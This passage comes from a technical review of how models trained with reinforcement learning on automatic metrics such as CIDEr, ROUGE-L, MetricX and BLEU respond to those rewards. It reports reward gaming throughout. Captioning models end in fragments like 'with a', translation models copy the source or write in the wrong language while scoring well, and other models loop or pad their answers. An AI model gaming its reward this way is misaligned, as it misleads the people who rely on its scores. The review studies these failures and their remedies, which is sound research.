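To fix this, they added CIDEr with equal weight and called the combination SPIDEr. CIDEr compares runs of one to four words with the references and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset. The awkward joins in a phrase loop rarely occur in human captions, so they don't raise the CIDEr score. All four captions printed for the SPIDEr model are complete sentences or phrases, such as "a red fire truck is on a city street" for the fire truck.

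In a test on 492 images, three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent. The majority rated 38% of the maximum-likelihood model's captions okay or better. A model trained on a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and METEOR, another overlap score, did significantly better. The SPIDEr model beat the blend by another 4 percentage points, although it scored lower on every metric in the blend. Human-written captions, rated separately, reached 87%.

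These ratings mainly measure content, because the definitions given to raters cover whether a caption describes the image correctly, specifically and completely, but not whether it is grammatical. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also left the SPICE-only model out of the test, so the only evidence against its captions is examples. Still, training on overlap scores clearly produced better captions than maximum likelihood did. The five references per image may have helped, since a single reference can easily omit something plainly visible.

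### Captions that end in "with a"

CIDEr prevents endless loops, but captioning models trained on it can stop mid-phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two models on CIDEr with self-critical training. Afterwards, 46.4% of the simpler model's captions and 43.7% of the better model's broke off after words like "with a", "on a" or "of a". Neither model did this before reinforcement learning. On the dataset's online test, the better model's rate was 72.7%.

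One of these captions, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a high CIDEr score of 160.1. Guo and colleagues removed such endings and scored the captions again to see how much the endings had contributed to the scores.

| Training | CIDEr, simpler model | CIDEr, better model | Broken endings, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 89.8 | 95.1 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward | 101.8 | 105.7 | 43.7% |
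| CIDEr reward, broken endings removed | 96.1 | 100.8 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, only familiar four-word runs allowed | 96.7 | 102.0 | 0% |

For both models, removing the endings erased almost half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The better model's METEOR score fell below its level before reinforcement learning, to 24.1 from 24.8.

Rennie and colleagues, who introduced self-critical training, had seen the same problem. A captioning model outputs an invisible marker to end each caption. When they left this marker out of the CIDEr calculation, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, even though their version of CIDEr already had safeguards against gaming. They solved the problem by counting the marker as a word. Guo and colleagues do not say whether their reward counted the marker, so its omission is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of their broken captions.

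A simplified example with the F1 score for word pairs shows why the marker matters. Suppose a model can write the complete caption "a man rides a skateboard" or add "on a" and stop there. Some people describing the image would also stop after "skateboard", while others would add "on a ramp".

| Reference | Marker counted? | Complete caption | Caption ending in "on a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at "skateboard" | No | 1.00 | 0.80 |
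| Continues with "on a ramp" | No | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Ends at "skateboard" | Yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Continues with "on a ramp" | Yes | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If the marker isn't counted, breaking off a caption raises its expected score when the chance that a reference continues is above about 51%. If the marker is counted, the broken caption also loses the match for stopping in the right place, which raises the threshold to 64% and discourages fragments without ruling them out.

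Guo and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They collected all runs of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the human captions. During training, the model could choose only words that continued one of these runs, which cut its choices at each step from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. They also trained on the best of several sampled captions. The broken endings disappeared. With four-word runs, the better model scored 102.0, which is lower than the old captions scored with their broken endings but slightly higher than they scored with those endings removed.

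A more flexible filter, which used a small language model to determine which words were acceptable, lowered the score even less. With it, the better model scored 105.9, about as high as with unrestricted training, and still produced no broken endings. On the online test, though, this version scored 104.3, against 109.3 for the unrestricted model. A high score therefore did not always require fragments, although producing them was an easy way to get one.

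Ten volunteers compared captions for 200 images, with five judgments per image. The version with the four-word restriction won 400 comparisons, the unrestricted one won 251, and 349 were ties. The preference is clear but smaller than one might expect. If the unrestricted model left 43.7% of these captions unfinished too, and volunteers had always rejected an unfinished caption, the restricted version would have won about 437 comparisons from those captions alone. Some volunteers evidently tolerated a trailing "with a" if the rest of the caption was right. The volunteers did not compare either version with the model before reinforcement learning.

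### Learned metrics as rewards for translation

In translation, many researchers have replaced BLEU with learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, which are models trained to predict human ratings of translations. Some of these can score a translation using only the source sentence, without a reference. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses such metrics as rewards with GRPO.

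An early study, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), did find benefits for readers. It trained models on BLEURT and asked crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese into English. For each pair of models, there were 50 comparisons per language, each judged by three workers. The BLEURT models left out less of the meaning, but the results for adequacy were uneven. It also found that quality could improve while BLEU fell.

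Learned metrics miss different errors than overlap scores do. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) shows training runs in which the learned reward rises while translation quality declines. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined what such a reward can miss by using MetricX, which runs from −25 to 0 (best) in their setup, to score several bad Chinese translations of an English sentence about gymnastics.

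| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese text with added content | −2.05 |
| Korean instead of Chinese | −2.36 |
| The same Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |
| English, slightly reworded | −3.08 |

All four score within about three points of perfect. In some language directions, models trained on such rewards learned to just repeat the source sentence.

To prevent this, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For other outputs, they added a term to the MetricX score:

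reward = MetricX + 20 × F1 of aligned words

A word counts as aligned if the other text contains a word with a similar meaning. Missing content lowers recall, and added or repeated content lowers precision. But words copied from the source align perfectly with themselves, so this fix could lead the model to mix languages. The researchers therefore used another program to find and mask the foreign words before calculating the F1 score.

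Adding a second reward can also make results worse if its scores vary much more than the first's. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easy Japanese, using BLEURT for accuracy and a formula for readability. Standard GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the reward that varies more dominates the combined advantage. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the combined advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

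In this experiment, scores from the readability formula varied more. A version of Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini, rather than human readers, then compared the translations with those of the original model. It preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for standard GRPO.

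The best recent evidence from human evaluation is in Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), which describes versions of the Gemma 3 language model trained further for translation. Google first fine-tuned them on translations by people and by its Gemini model, and then used reinforcement learning with five rewards. Two were learned metrics, MetricX and a model that marks individual errors. The others were an overlap score, an LLM judge that penalizes phrases a native speaker would not use, and a general reward model. Some rewards apply to specific words, so a clumsy phrase is not rewarded just because the rest of the sentence is good.

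Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten language pairs. For each document, the same translator rated every model's version. In the table, lower scores are better, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
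| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| Average | 6.43 | 5.85 | 7.94 |

At the same size, TranslateGemma was better on seven language pairs, about the same on the two pairs into German, and worse from Japanese to English. The team traced the Japanese result to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Training that relies heavily on learned metrics can therefore improve translations for people. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the translators did not rate the models that had only been fine-tuned.

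The automatic scores were more favorable than the human ones. For the larger model, MetricX fell 23.5%, from 4.04 to 3.09, while the average human error score fell 9% (lower is better on both). The smaller model beat the larger Gemma 3 on MetricX, 3.60 to 4.04, but the translators rated it worse on seven of the ten pairs and better on only two.

One likely reason is that training favored high MetricX scores twice. MetricX helped choose the best of 128 Gemini translations of each source text for fine-tuning, then served as a reward in reinforcement learning. But the smaller model also scored slightly above the larger Gemma 3 on COMET, which was not used as a reward. Either the two metrics miss some of the same errors, or the difference comes partly from the test texts. The automatic scores come from an earlier test set with 55 language pairs, while the translators' documents include chapters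 from books.

The organizers of machine translation's main annual competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. The official ranking uses human ratings instead.

### Which defects depend on the metric

Broken endings appear both in captions trained on CIDEr and in long summaries trained on ROUGE-L. The tasks have little in common, but both scores, like Google's GLEU reward, give credit for matching words in an unfinished phrase. Wu and colleagues print no translations from their model after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether those had broken endings too. Their mixed objective may have prevented the defect, as one largely did for Paulus and colleagues.

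Repetition varies more with the metric. The cleanest evidence is the comparison between SPICE and SPIDEr, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues used the same model, images and training method for both. Training on SPICE alone led to phrase loops. SPIDEr adds a score based on word sequences, and the loops disappeared from the published examples. MetricX poses a different risk because it can give a good score to a translation that appears twice in full.

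Copying the source and writing in the wrong language are problems for rewards that do not use a reference. An overlap score would give an English sentence almost no credit against a Chinese reference, but it also undervalues correct translations that are worded differently from the reference.

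## Language models trained on ROUGE-L in 2025

Most of the models in the earlier experiments were small networks, and some produced text that ended abruptly or repeated itself even before reinforcement learning. Instruction-tuned language models already write fluently, so training them on ROUGE has less room to improve their writing and more room to make it worse. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train such models on ROUGE-L and on three other rewards, then had an LLM judge and human readers rate the answers.

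The researchers used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models answered open-ended prompts whose reference answers averaged 185 words. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from three datasets. ELI5 contains questions that Reddit users answered in simple terms, Alpaca contains instructions that an older OpenAI model answered, and LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that language models wrote to fit them.

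### Four rewards, one starting model

Two of the rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, compare the answer with the reference. The third, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, scores the answer without a reference. It was trained on 80,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The fourth is the team's own scorer, PrefBERT, which has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a rating, having been trained on 19,000 answers whose ratings from 1 to 5 were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the team also trained the same Qwen models directly on the references with maximum likelihood.

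The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter models. The last column is the share of answers that use markdown, a set of simple codes for formatting such as headings and lists.

| Training | LLM judge (1–5) | Readers (1–5) | Repeated word pairs | Words per answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.69% | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.59% | 182 | 22% |
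| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.55% | 180 | 24% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.18% | 710 | 67% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.34% | 258 | 81% |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.29% | 146 | 16% |

Training on ROUGE-L nearly doubled the share of repeated word pairs. The judge, GPT-4, rated the trained model's answers 0.22 points lower than the base model's, while readers rated them 0.10 points higher.

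### Is either gap large enough to matter?

The judge rated answers to 3,346 test prompts. If the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is a guess, the average difference has a standard error of 0.02. The choice of test prompts therefore doesn't explain the gap in the judge's ratings, which is also nearly the same size in all three datasets. But the gap is small, and it compares only one training run with the base model.

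The readers, four of the paper's authors, rated answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each dataset. With the same guess, the standard error is 0.10, as large as the gap. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take more than 1,100 prompts.

The published averages are also inconsistent. Each dataset had 50 prompts, so a model's overall score should be the plain average of its three dataset scores. The ROUGE-L model's scores of 3.40, 2.9 and 3.3 average 3.20, and the base model's scores of 3.31, 3.3 and 3.2 average 3.27. By these averages, readers liked the ROUGE-L answers slightly less than the base model's, so they did not disagree with the judge.

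Unequal numbers of prompts could explain some mismatches, but not PrefBERT's. Its overall score of 3.36 is lower than all three of its dataset scores (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), which is impossible for a weighted average, so at least one of these four numbers must be wrong.

The percentages also suggest that the sample was smaller than 150. The table reports the share of answers rated 4 or 5, which for the maximum-likelihood model is 10%, 25% and 10% in the three datasets and 13.41% overall. No count out of 150 gives 13.41%, but 11 out of 82 does. Samples of 20, 20 and 40 prompts would give 2, 5 and 4 such answers, or 11 in all, and two more prompts would bring the total to 82. The same sample sizes reproduce the overall percentages for the base model and the BERTScore model, but not for the ROUGE-L model. With 82 prompts, the standard error of the gap in readers' ratings would be about 0.13.

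If readers did like the ROUGE-L answers a little better, the judge's tendency to give long, formatted answers higher scores could plausibly explain the disagreement. Ranking the six models in the table by markdown use gives the same order as ranking them by the judge's score, except that the top two, whose scores differ by 0.01, change places. Ranking by length also swaps just one pair. ROUGE-L training made the answers slightly shorter and plainer, which would lower their scores with such a judge. However, six models are too few to separate this tendency from real differences in quality.

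The judge's prompt included the reference answer and an instruction to be as harsh as possible, while the readers' annotation tool showed the question and the models' answers. If anything, giving the judge the reference should have helped a model trained to match it.

ROUGE-L training lowered the judge's scores far more for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 3.21 to 2.62, and the share of its answers scoring 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 9%. The drop was largest on ELI5, from 3.61 to 2.66. Its references are casual Reddit comments, and the model trained directly on them scored only 2.18, so part of the drop may come from learning to write more like Reddit. Human readers did not rate any of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, so there is no human check on the largest apparent harm from the ROUGE-L reward in this study.

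### Where the repeated word pairs come from

The ROUGE-L model's answers are 12 words shorter than the base model's, and shorter texts normally repeat less, so length cannot explain the rise in repetition. At the new rate, an answer of average length has about 16 repeated pairs, compared with 9 before.

That might reflect a slight change in every answer or a severe fault in a few. If 4% of the answers got stuck in a loop and repeated nearly every pair, while the rest stayed at the base model's rate, the average would be 8.5%. The published examples show only mild repetition. Li, Chang and colleagues criticize one answer, about the Tesla Model 3, for mentioning automatic emergency braking twice.

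The model trained directly on the references repeats almost as many pairs (8.29%), which suggests that the references may be part of the cause. If they are repetitive, both kinds of training would teach the model to repeat itself. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give a repetition rate for the references.

Two other results suggest that the references are not the whole cause. The model trained on BERTScore was rewarded against the same references, but it repeated slightly less than the base model. The ROUGE-L model's use of markdown moved about half of the way from the base model's level to the maximum-likelihood model's, and its length about a quarter, but its repetition moved slightly past the maximum-likelihood model's level. If the model were just picking up the style of the references, its repetition should also have moved only part of the way.

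ROUGE-L itself probably contributes to the repetition, possibly because it rewards common word pairs such as "of the" and "in a". A 185-word reference is likely to contain several of these pairs, so adding another to the answer has a good chance of extending the sequence of words it shares with the reference. A model that writes more of them would gain matches and repeat more pairs, without necessarily repeating any ideas. Listing the pairs that the model repeated would test this explanation.

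Li, Chang and colleagues suspect instead that the training signal was too weak, because the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. They think the weak signal may have led to vague, generic answers. However, GRPO's rescaling turns even small reward differences into full-sized updates. The signal may therefore have been noisy rather than weak, with a few accidental matches often determining which answer in a group of four scored highest.

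The small rise suggests that the optimization was fairly light. The model went through the prompts once, with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the base model. A gain of 0.05 is 5 points when ROUGE is multiplied by 100, more than the ROUGE-1 gain that came with unreadable summaries in a study by Paulus and colleagues. But Paulus and colleagues measured finished summaries, whereas GRPO's training reward comes from randomly sampled answers, whose scores can rise simply because the model becomes less random. Harder training on ROUGE-L could have affected the 3-billion-parameter model much more.

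### Answers that grew to the length limit

The general reward model had a much larger effect. By step 60 of training, the policy model was writing answers up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its final answers averaged 710 words. The judge gave them the highest score of any 3-billion-parameter model. Readers gave them 2.55, well below the base model's score, and complained that they were wordy yet incomplete. The token limit may have cut many of them short.

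Measuring repetition would not have revealed this problem, since these answers had the lowest rate of repeated pairs in the table despite being almost four times as long as the base model's. Readers evidently found many of the long answers good and many others very bad, which the average ratings don't show. On the Alpaca prompts, readers gave a 4 or 5 to 47.5% of the long answers and only 30% of the base model's, but the long answers had the lower average, 2.75 against 3.2.

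Training on ROUGE-L kept the answers at an average of 182 words, close to the references' average of 185, because its F1 score penalizes unmatched words. Training on BERTScore also kept the answers close to the reference length.

The model trained with PrefBERT wrote answers that were longer than the references, but raters liked them best among those from the 3-billion-parameter models. The raters had also developed PrefBERT, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. They didn't see the models' names, but this model's answers were probably easy to recognize because four out of five used markdown and at least three of the published ones begin with "Certainly!".

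One published example also casts doubt on how carefully the team checked content. The prompt is a request for three sentences on who Jagadeesh Kanna is. In the base model's answer, which is exactly three sentences long, he is an actor in Malayalam films. In the PrefBERT model's answer he is a technology entrepreneur, and in the reference answer, which comes from the largest Qwen2.5 model, he is an actor in Kannada films. Li, Chang and colleagues present this as a case where PrefBERT improved instruction following, and praise the entrepreneur answer for its depth without discussing which biography is true.

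### Repetition under topic and rubric rewards

A ROUGE reward can also reduce one kind of repetition. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to summarize several documents at once. Their main reward compares short topic phrases from the summary with those from each source document. Another version rewards ROUGE instead, and a third combines the two.

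All of these versions include a reward for keeping to a target length:

length reward = exp(−|target length − actual length| / target length)

A summary 50% too long gets 0.61, and one five times the target length gets 0.02. Some summaries in early trials were that long.

The researchers counted how often each model produced very long, repetitive output, for example more than 2,500 tokens. The table shows how often this happened on Multi-News, a news dataset whose reference summaries average 263 words, and on Multi-XScience, where models write a related-work paragraph for a scientific paper.

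| Training | ROUGE-1, Multi-News | Runaway outputs, Multi-News | Runaway outputs, Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.22 | 1.37% | 0.04% |
| Maximum likelihood | 43.24 | 3.92% | 3.14% |
| ROUGE and length rewards | 41.43 | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Topic and length rewards | 39.62 | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Topic, ROUGE and length rewards | 43.51 | 0.14% | 0.08% |

Runaway outputs became less common after reinforcement learning on ROUGE and more common after maximum-likelihood training. This offers another explanation for the high repetition of the maximum-likelihood model in the PrefBERT study, since training directly on references can cause loops even if the references contain none.

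The fall in runaway outputs is consistent with the rise in repeated pairs under ROUGE-L, because F1 penalizes runaway outputs much more heavily. During training, the program cut summaries off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. Against a 263-word reference, a summary of that length cannot have an F1 above 0.51 even if it contains every word of the reference, and a loop will match much less. A few extra repeated pairs in a summary of normal length barely lower F1. The length reward also discouraged loops, and since every version included it, the experiment does not show how much ROUGE contributed to the fall in runaway outputs.

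Two of the researchers also read 200 summaries from the models trained with reinforcement learning, looking for topic words overused to collect rewards, and found no cases. With a sample of 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, well above the rate of runaway outputs. The check did not cover grammar or general readability.

Repetition within ordinary-length texts rose under one reward for stories and fell under another. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. In their baseline method, an LLM judge scores each story against a fixed rubric, a checklist of qualities. In their own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. They add a criterion every 100 steps and give it half of the total weight.

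The starting model scored 11.51 on a measure of repeated word sequences, where lower is better. The fixed rubric raised this to 13.58, and the new method lowered it to 7.52. The fixed rubric also led to stray non-English tokens in some stories. Even so, three LLM judges preferred the fixed-rubric stories to the starting model's in 52% to 61% of comparisons, so their preferences did not reveal the extra repetition.

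Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the new method and one from the starting model, and preferred the new method's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently chosen the new story 70.5% of the time, they would have been expected to agree on 38%. The preference is clear, but it can't be credited to the lower repetition alone. The annotators did not rate the fixed-rubric stories, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the rise from 11.51 to 13.58.

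Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The models' stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that quality rose and then fell as they selected summaries more strictly for ROUGE.

Some repetition is visible only when outputs are compared, such as the stock phrases in Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized summaries. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) measured how much generated headlines resemble one another. Headlines from maximum-likelihood training had a similarity score of 18.02. Reinforcement learning on a reward that includes readers' engagement lowered the score to 9.93 but also lowered ROUGE.

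In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a smaller model learned to summarize recordings by imitating a larger one. The smaller model sometimes produced repetitive phrases that the larger model nevertheless scored highly. To correct this, the researchers added another stage of training based on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of summaries.

### Few new tests with readers

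Recent GRPO studies seldom report human ratings of the same model's summaries before and after training on ROUGE, which would show whether the training made them read better. Li, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the summaries instead of human readers, asked it only about topics, and excluded the model trained on ROUGE without topic rewards. *HAEPO* (2025) reports human ratings of Reddit summaries, in which the GRPO models averaged 3.9 and 4.0. Their reward combined an F1 score, similarity of meaning and closeness to a target length. But the ratings compare training methods, so they do not show whether the reward improved the summaries.

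*MMLDSum-LLM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to summarize long documents with images. ROUGE made up 15% of the GRPO reward and length control another 15%. The rest rewarded keywords and agreement with the images. For a 7-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-1 rose from 41 with ordinary maximum-likelihood training to 51 with the full training method. The summaries' coherence scores rose from 4.44 to 4.79 when rated by GPT-4o, and from 3.87 to 4.01 when rated by GPT-5.

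These results are more favorable than those for ROUGE-L in the PrefBERT study, but the references were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that three models, including GPT-4o, scored highly. GPT-4o is therefore likely to give a high score to a summary that resembles one of these references. People checked a sample of the references but did not rate the trained models' summaries.

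Stronger human evidence comes from a study of advertising headlines that predates GRPO. Kanungo, Negi and Rajan (2021), in *Ad Headline Generation using Self-Critical Masked Language Model*, trained a BERT model on more than 500,000 Amazon advertising campaigns, whose headlines average six words. They hid some words of each human-written headline and trained the model to fill them in. After maximum-likelihood training, they added self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. They also trained the model without a reward for up to the same total of 30 passes through the data, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain any difference.

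The reward raised ROUGE-L by 1.25 points. In a blind test, three crowd workers rated each of about 5,000 headlines. The average rating was 2.07% above that of human-written headlines with the reward, compared with 1.15% without it. On the three-point scale, this is a gain of only about 0.02 points. The reward mainly increased the number of headlines that workers found both correct and attractive.

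The reward had almost no effect on grammar. In a separate check of about 10,000 headlines, workers judged 98.13% grammatical with the reward and 98.12% without it, compared with 93.14% of those written by people. Le and colleagues had found that a ROUGE reward greatly improved grammar, but their baseline often wrote broken headlines. The advertising model made almost no grammatical errors even without the reward. The training method may have helped prevent new errors, because the model filled gaps in a human-written headline instead of composing the whole text, and so had little room to learn the trailing fragments seen in long summaries.

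## BLEU as a reward when the references are good

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to follow instructions with BLEU as the only reward. On standard benchmarks, their largest Qwen model scored nearly as well as the same model trained with a reward model. This is the strongest recent evidence that a word-overlap reward can work. They credit the result partly to good references, but their experiments suggest that the choice of prompts and the starting model matter at least as much as the references.

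### How often BLEU matches users' choices

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked how often the answer people prefer also has the higher BLEU score. They sampled about 900 comparisons without ties from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They had nine language models write reference answers to the prompts.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
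|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction and 77.6% in the section on this experiment. BLEU is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

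ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs in the Reddit study by Stiennon and colleagues, but both summaries in each pair came from the same model. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from two different models, which can differ a lot in ability. GRPO compares several answers from one model, so BLEU is probably right less often during training than the 74.2% measured on Chatbot Arena.

References from a strong model help because they usually contain the right facts in the requested format. For example, one prompt is a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gives 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. An answer with that figure has a BLEU of 0.18, and an answer with several wrong figures has 0.10. If a weak model had put a wrong figure in the reference, matching it would have raised the score just as much.

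BLEU also agreed less with users as the difference in length between references and answers grew (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini was the top-ranked chatbot of those that wrote references, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences in long texts obscure the useful matches. Another likely cause is BLEU's penalty for short outputs, which multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c) when an answer of c words is shorter than its reference of r words.

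| Reference length | Factor for a 100-word answer | Factor for a 120-word answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 450 words | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.1 |

Against the 450-word reference, the 100-word answer needs more than twice the precision of the 120-word answer to score higher, so BLEU does little more than compare their lengths. Using several references reduces this problem, because BLEU bases its brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the answer. But five references did only about two points better than a single one from Claude.

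### Training on the prompts with the lowest scores

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the Tulu 3 dataset. People wrote about 45% of its references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers had the untrained model answer every prompt, then kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They made one pass through these prompts to train the model with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

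The two Qwen models had not been through their developer's instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B needed maximum-likelihood training on the whole pool before it could handle chat prompts. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
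| Maximum likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Maximum likelihood, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised the larger Qwen model's average by 10.3 points, 1.3 less than training with the reward model did. That gap comes entirely from one benchmark with only 80 questions, and BLEU is slightly ahead on average across the other three. Matching a single reference did not hurt performance on creative tasks either, where the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2.

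BLEU compares less favorably with maximum-likelihood training. One pass over the references gave 40.0, but GRPO took 1,250 training steps, many more than that pass. When Chang and colleagues gave maximum-likelihood training the same number of steps, it overtook BLEU on both Qwen models. They point out that no comparison between such different methods is completely fair. Still, the results don't show that rewarding overlap with a set of references works better than imitating them.

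The choice of prompts made a large difference. With 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model reached 45.3 when its initial BLEU on them was low, 40.7 when the prompts were random, and 33.4, below the base model's score, when its initial BLEU was high. Perhaps the high-BLEU prompts had short, predictable references, which would teach the model to give terse answers, which the judge scores lower. The paper does not give reference lengths for each group.

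### What the random reward rules out

Earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve some Qwen models at mathematics. To check for this effect, Chang and colleagues rewarded each answer with a random number between 0 and 1, because a constant reward like the one Choshen and colleagues used in translation would have no effect under GRPO. GRPO rescales random rewards into advantages as large as those from real rewards.

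The random reward raised the larger model's average by one point and lowered the smaller model's by more than four. The BLEU scores must therefore contain useful information about the answers, since the gains under BLEU can't be explained by extra training steps alone or by the model simply giving more probability to outputs it already favored.

That information could be fairly basic, because the base model sometimes ignored the prompt altogether. In one published example, a user asks for headlines about bio-energy, and the model writes a programming exercise with some Korean in it. Any reward that favors relevant answers of sensible length would help prevent such responses.

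Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They also trained base Qwen models with GRPO on BLEU, using references written by GPT-4o-mini. For another reward, they used small programs to check whether an answer resembled the reference in length, paragraphs and formatting, but not content.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Average over five benchmarks |
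|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 |
| Style checks only | 18.1 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 26.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 |

The style checks alone produced 60% of BLEU's gain, so much of what a base model learns from BLEU may be the right length and layout for an answer.

BLEU did worse here than in *BLEUBERI*. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.6 with BLEU, 37.3 with the reward model and 36.3 with maximum likelihood. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, which may explain part of the difference. BLEU was also only a baseline for their own method (the last row in the table), so they had less reason to tune it.

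### Length, repetition and "Certainly!"

Chang and colleagues also measured the answers' repetition rate, which is the average share of repeated sequences of one, two, three and four words.

| Model and training | Tokens per answer | Repetition | Answers with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maximum likelihood | 947 | 20.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | 686 | 15.5% | 71.2% |
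| Llama-3.1-8B, maximum likelihood | 675 | 17.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | 578 | 18.9% | 62.1% |

There are no figures for the base models, so we can't tell whether BLEU increased repetition, as ROUGE-L did in the study by Li, Chang and colleagues. For Qwen, the differences in repetition follow answer length. On the benchmark where all three versions of the larger model wrote fairly short answers, their repetition rates were between 11.0% and 11.4%. But the BLEU-trained version of Llama wrote the shortest answers and repeated itself most, so length can't be the reason there.

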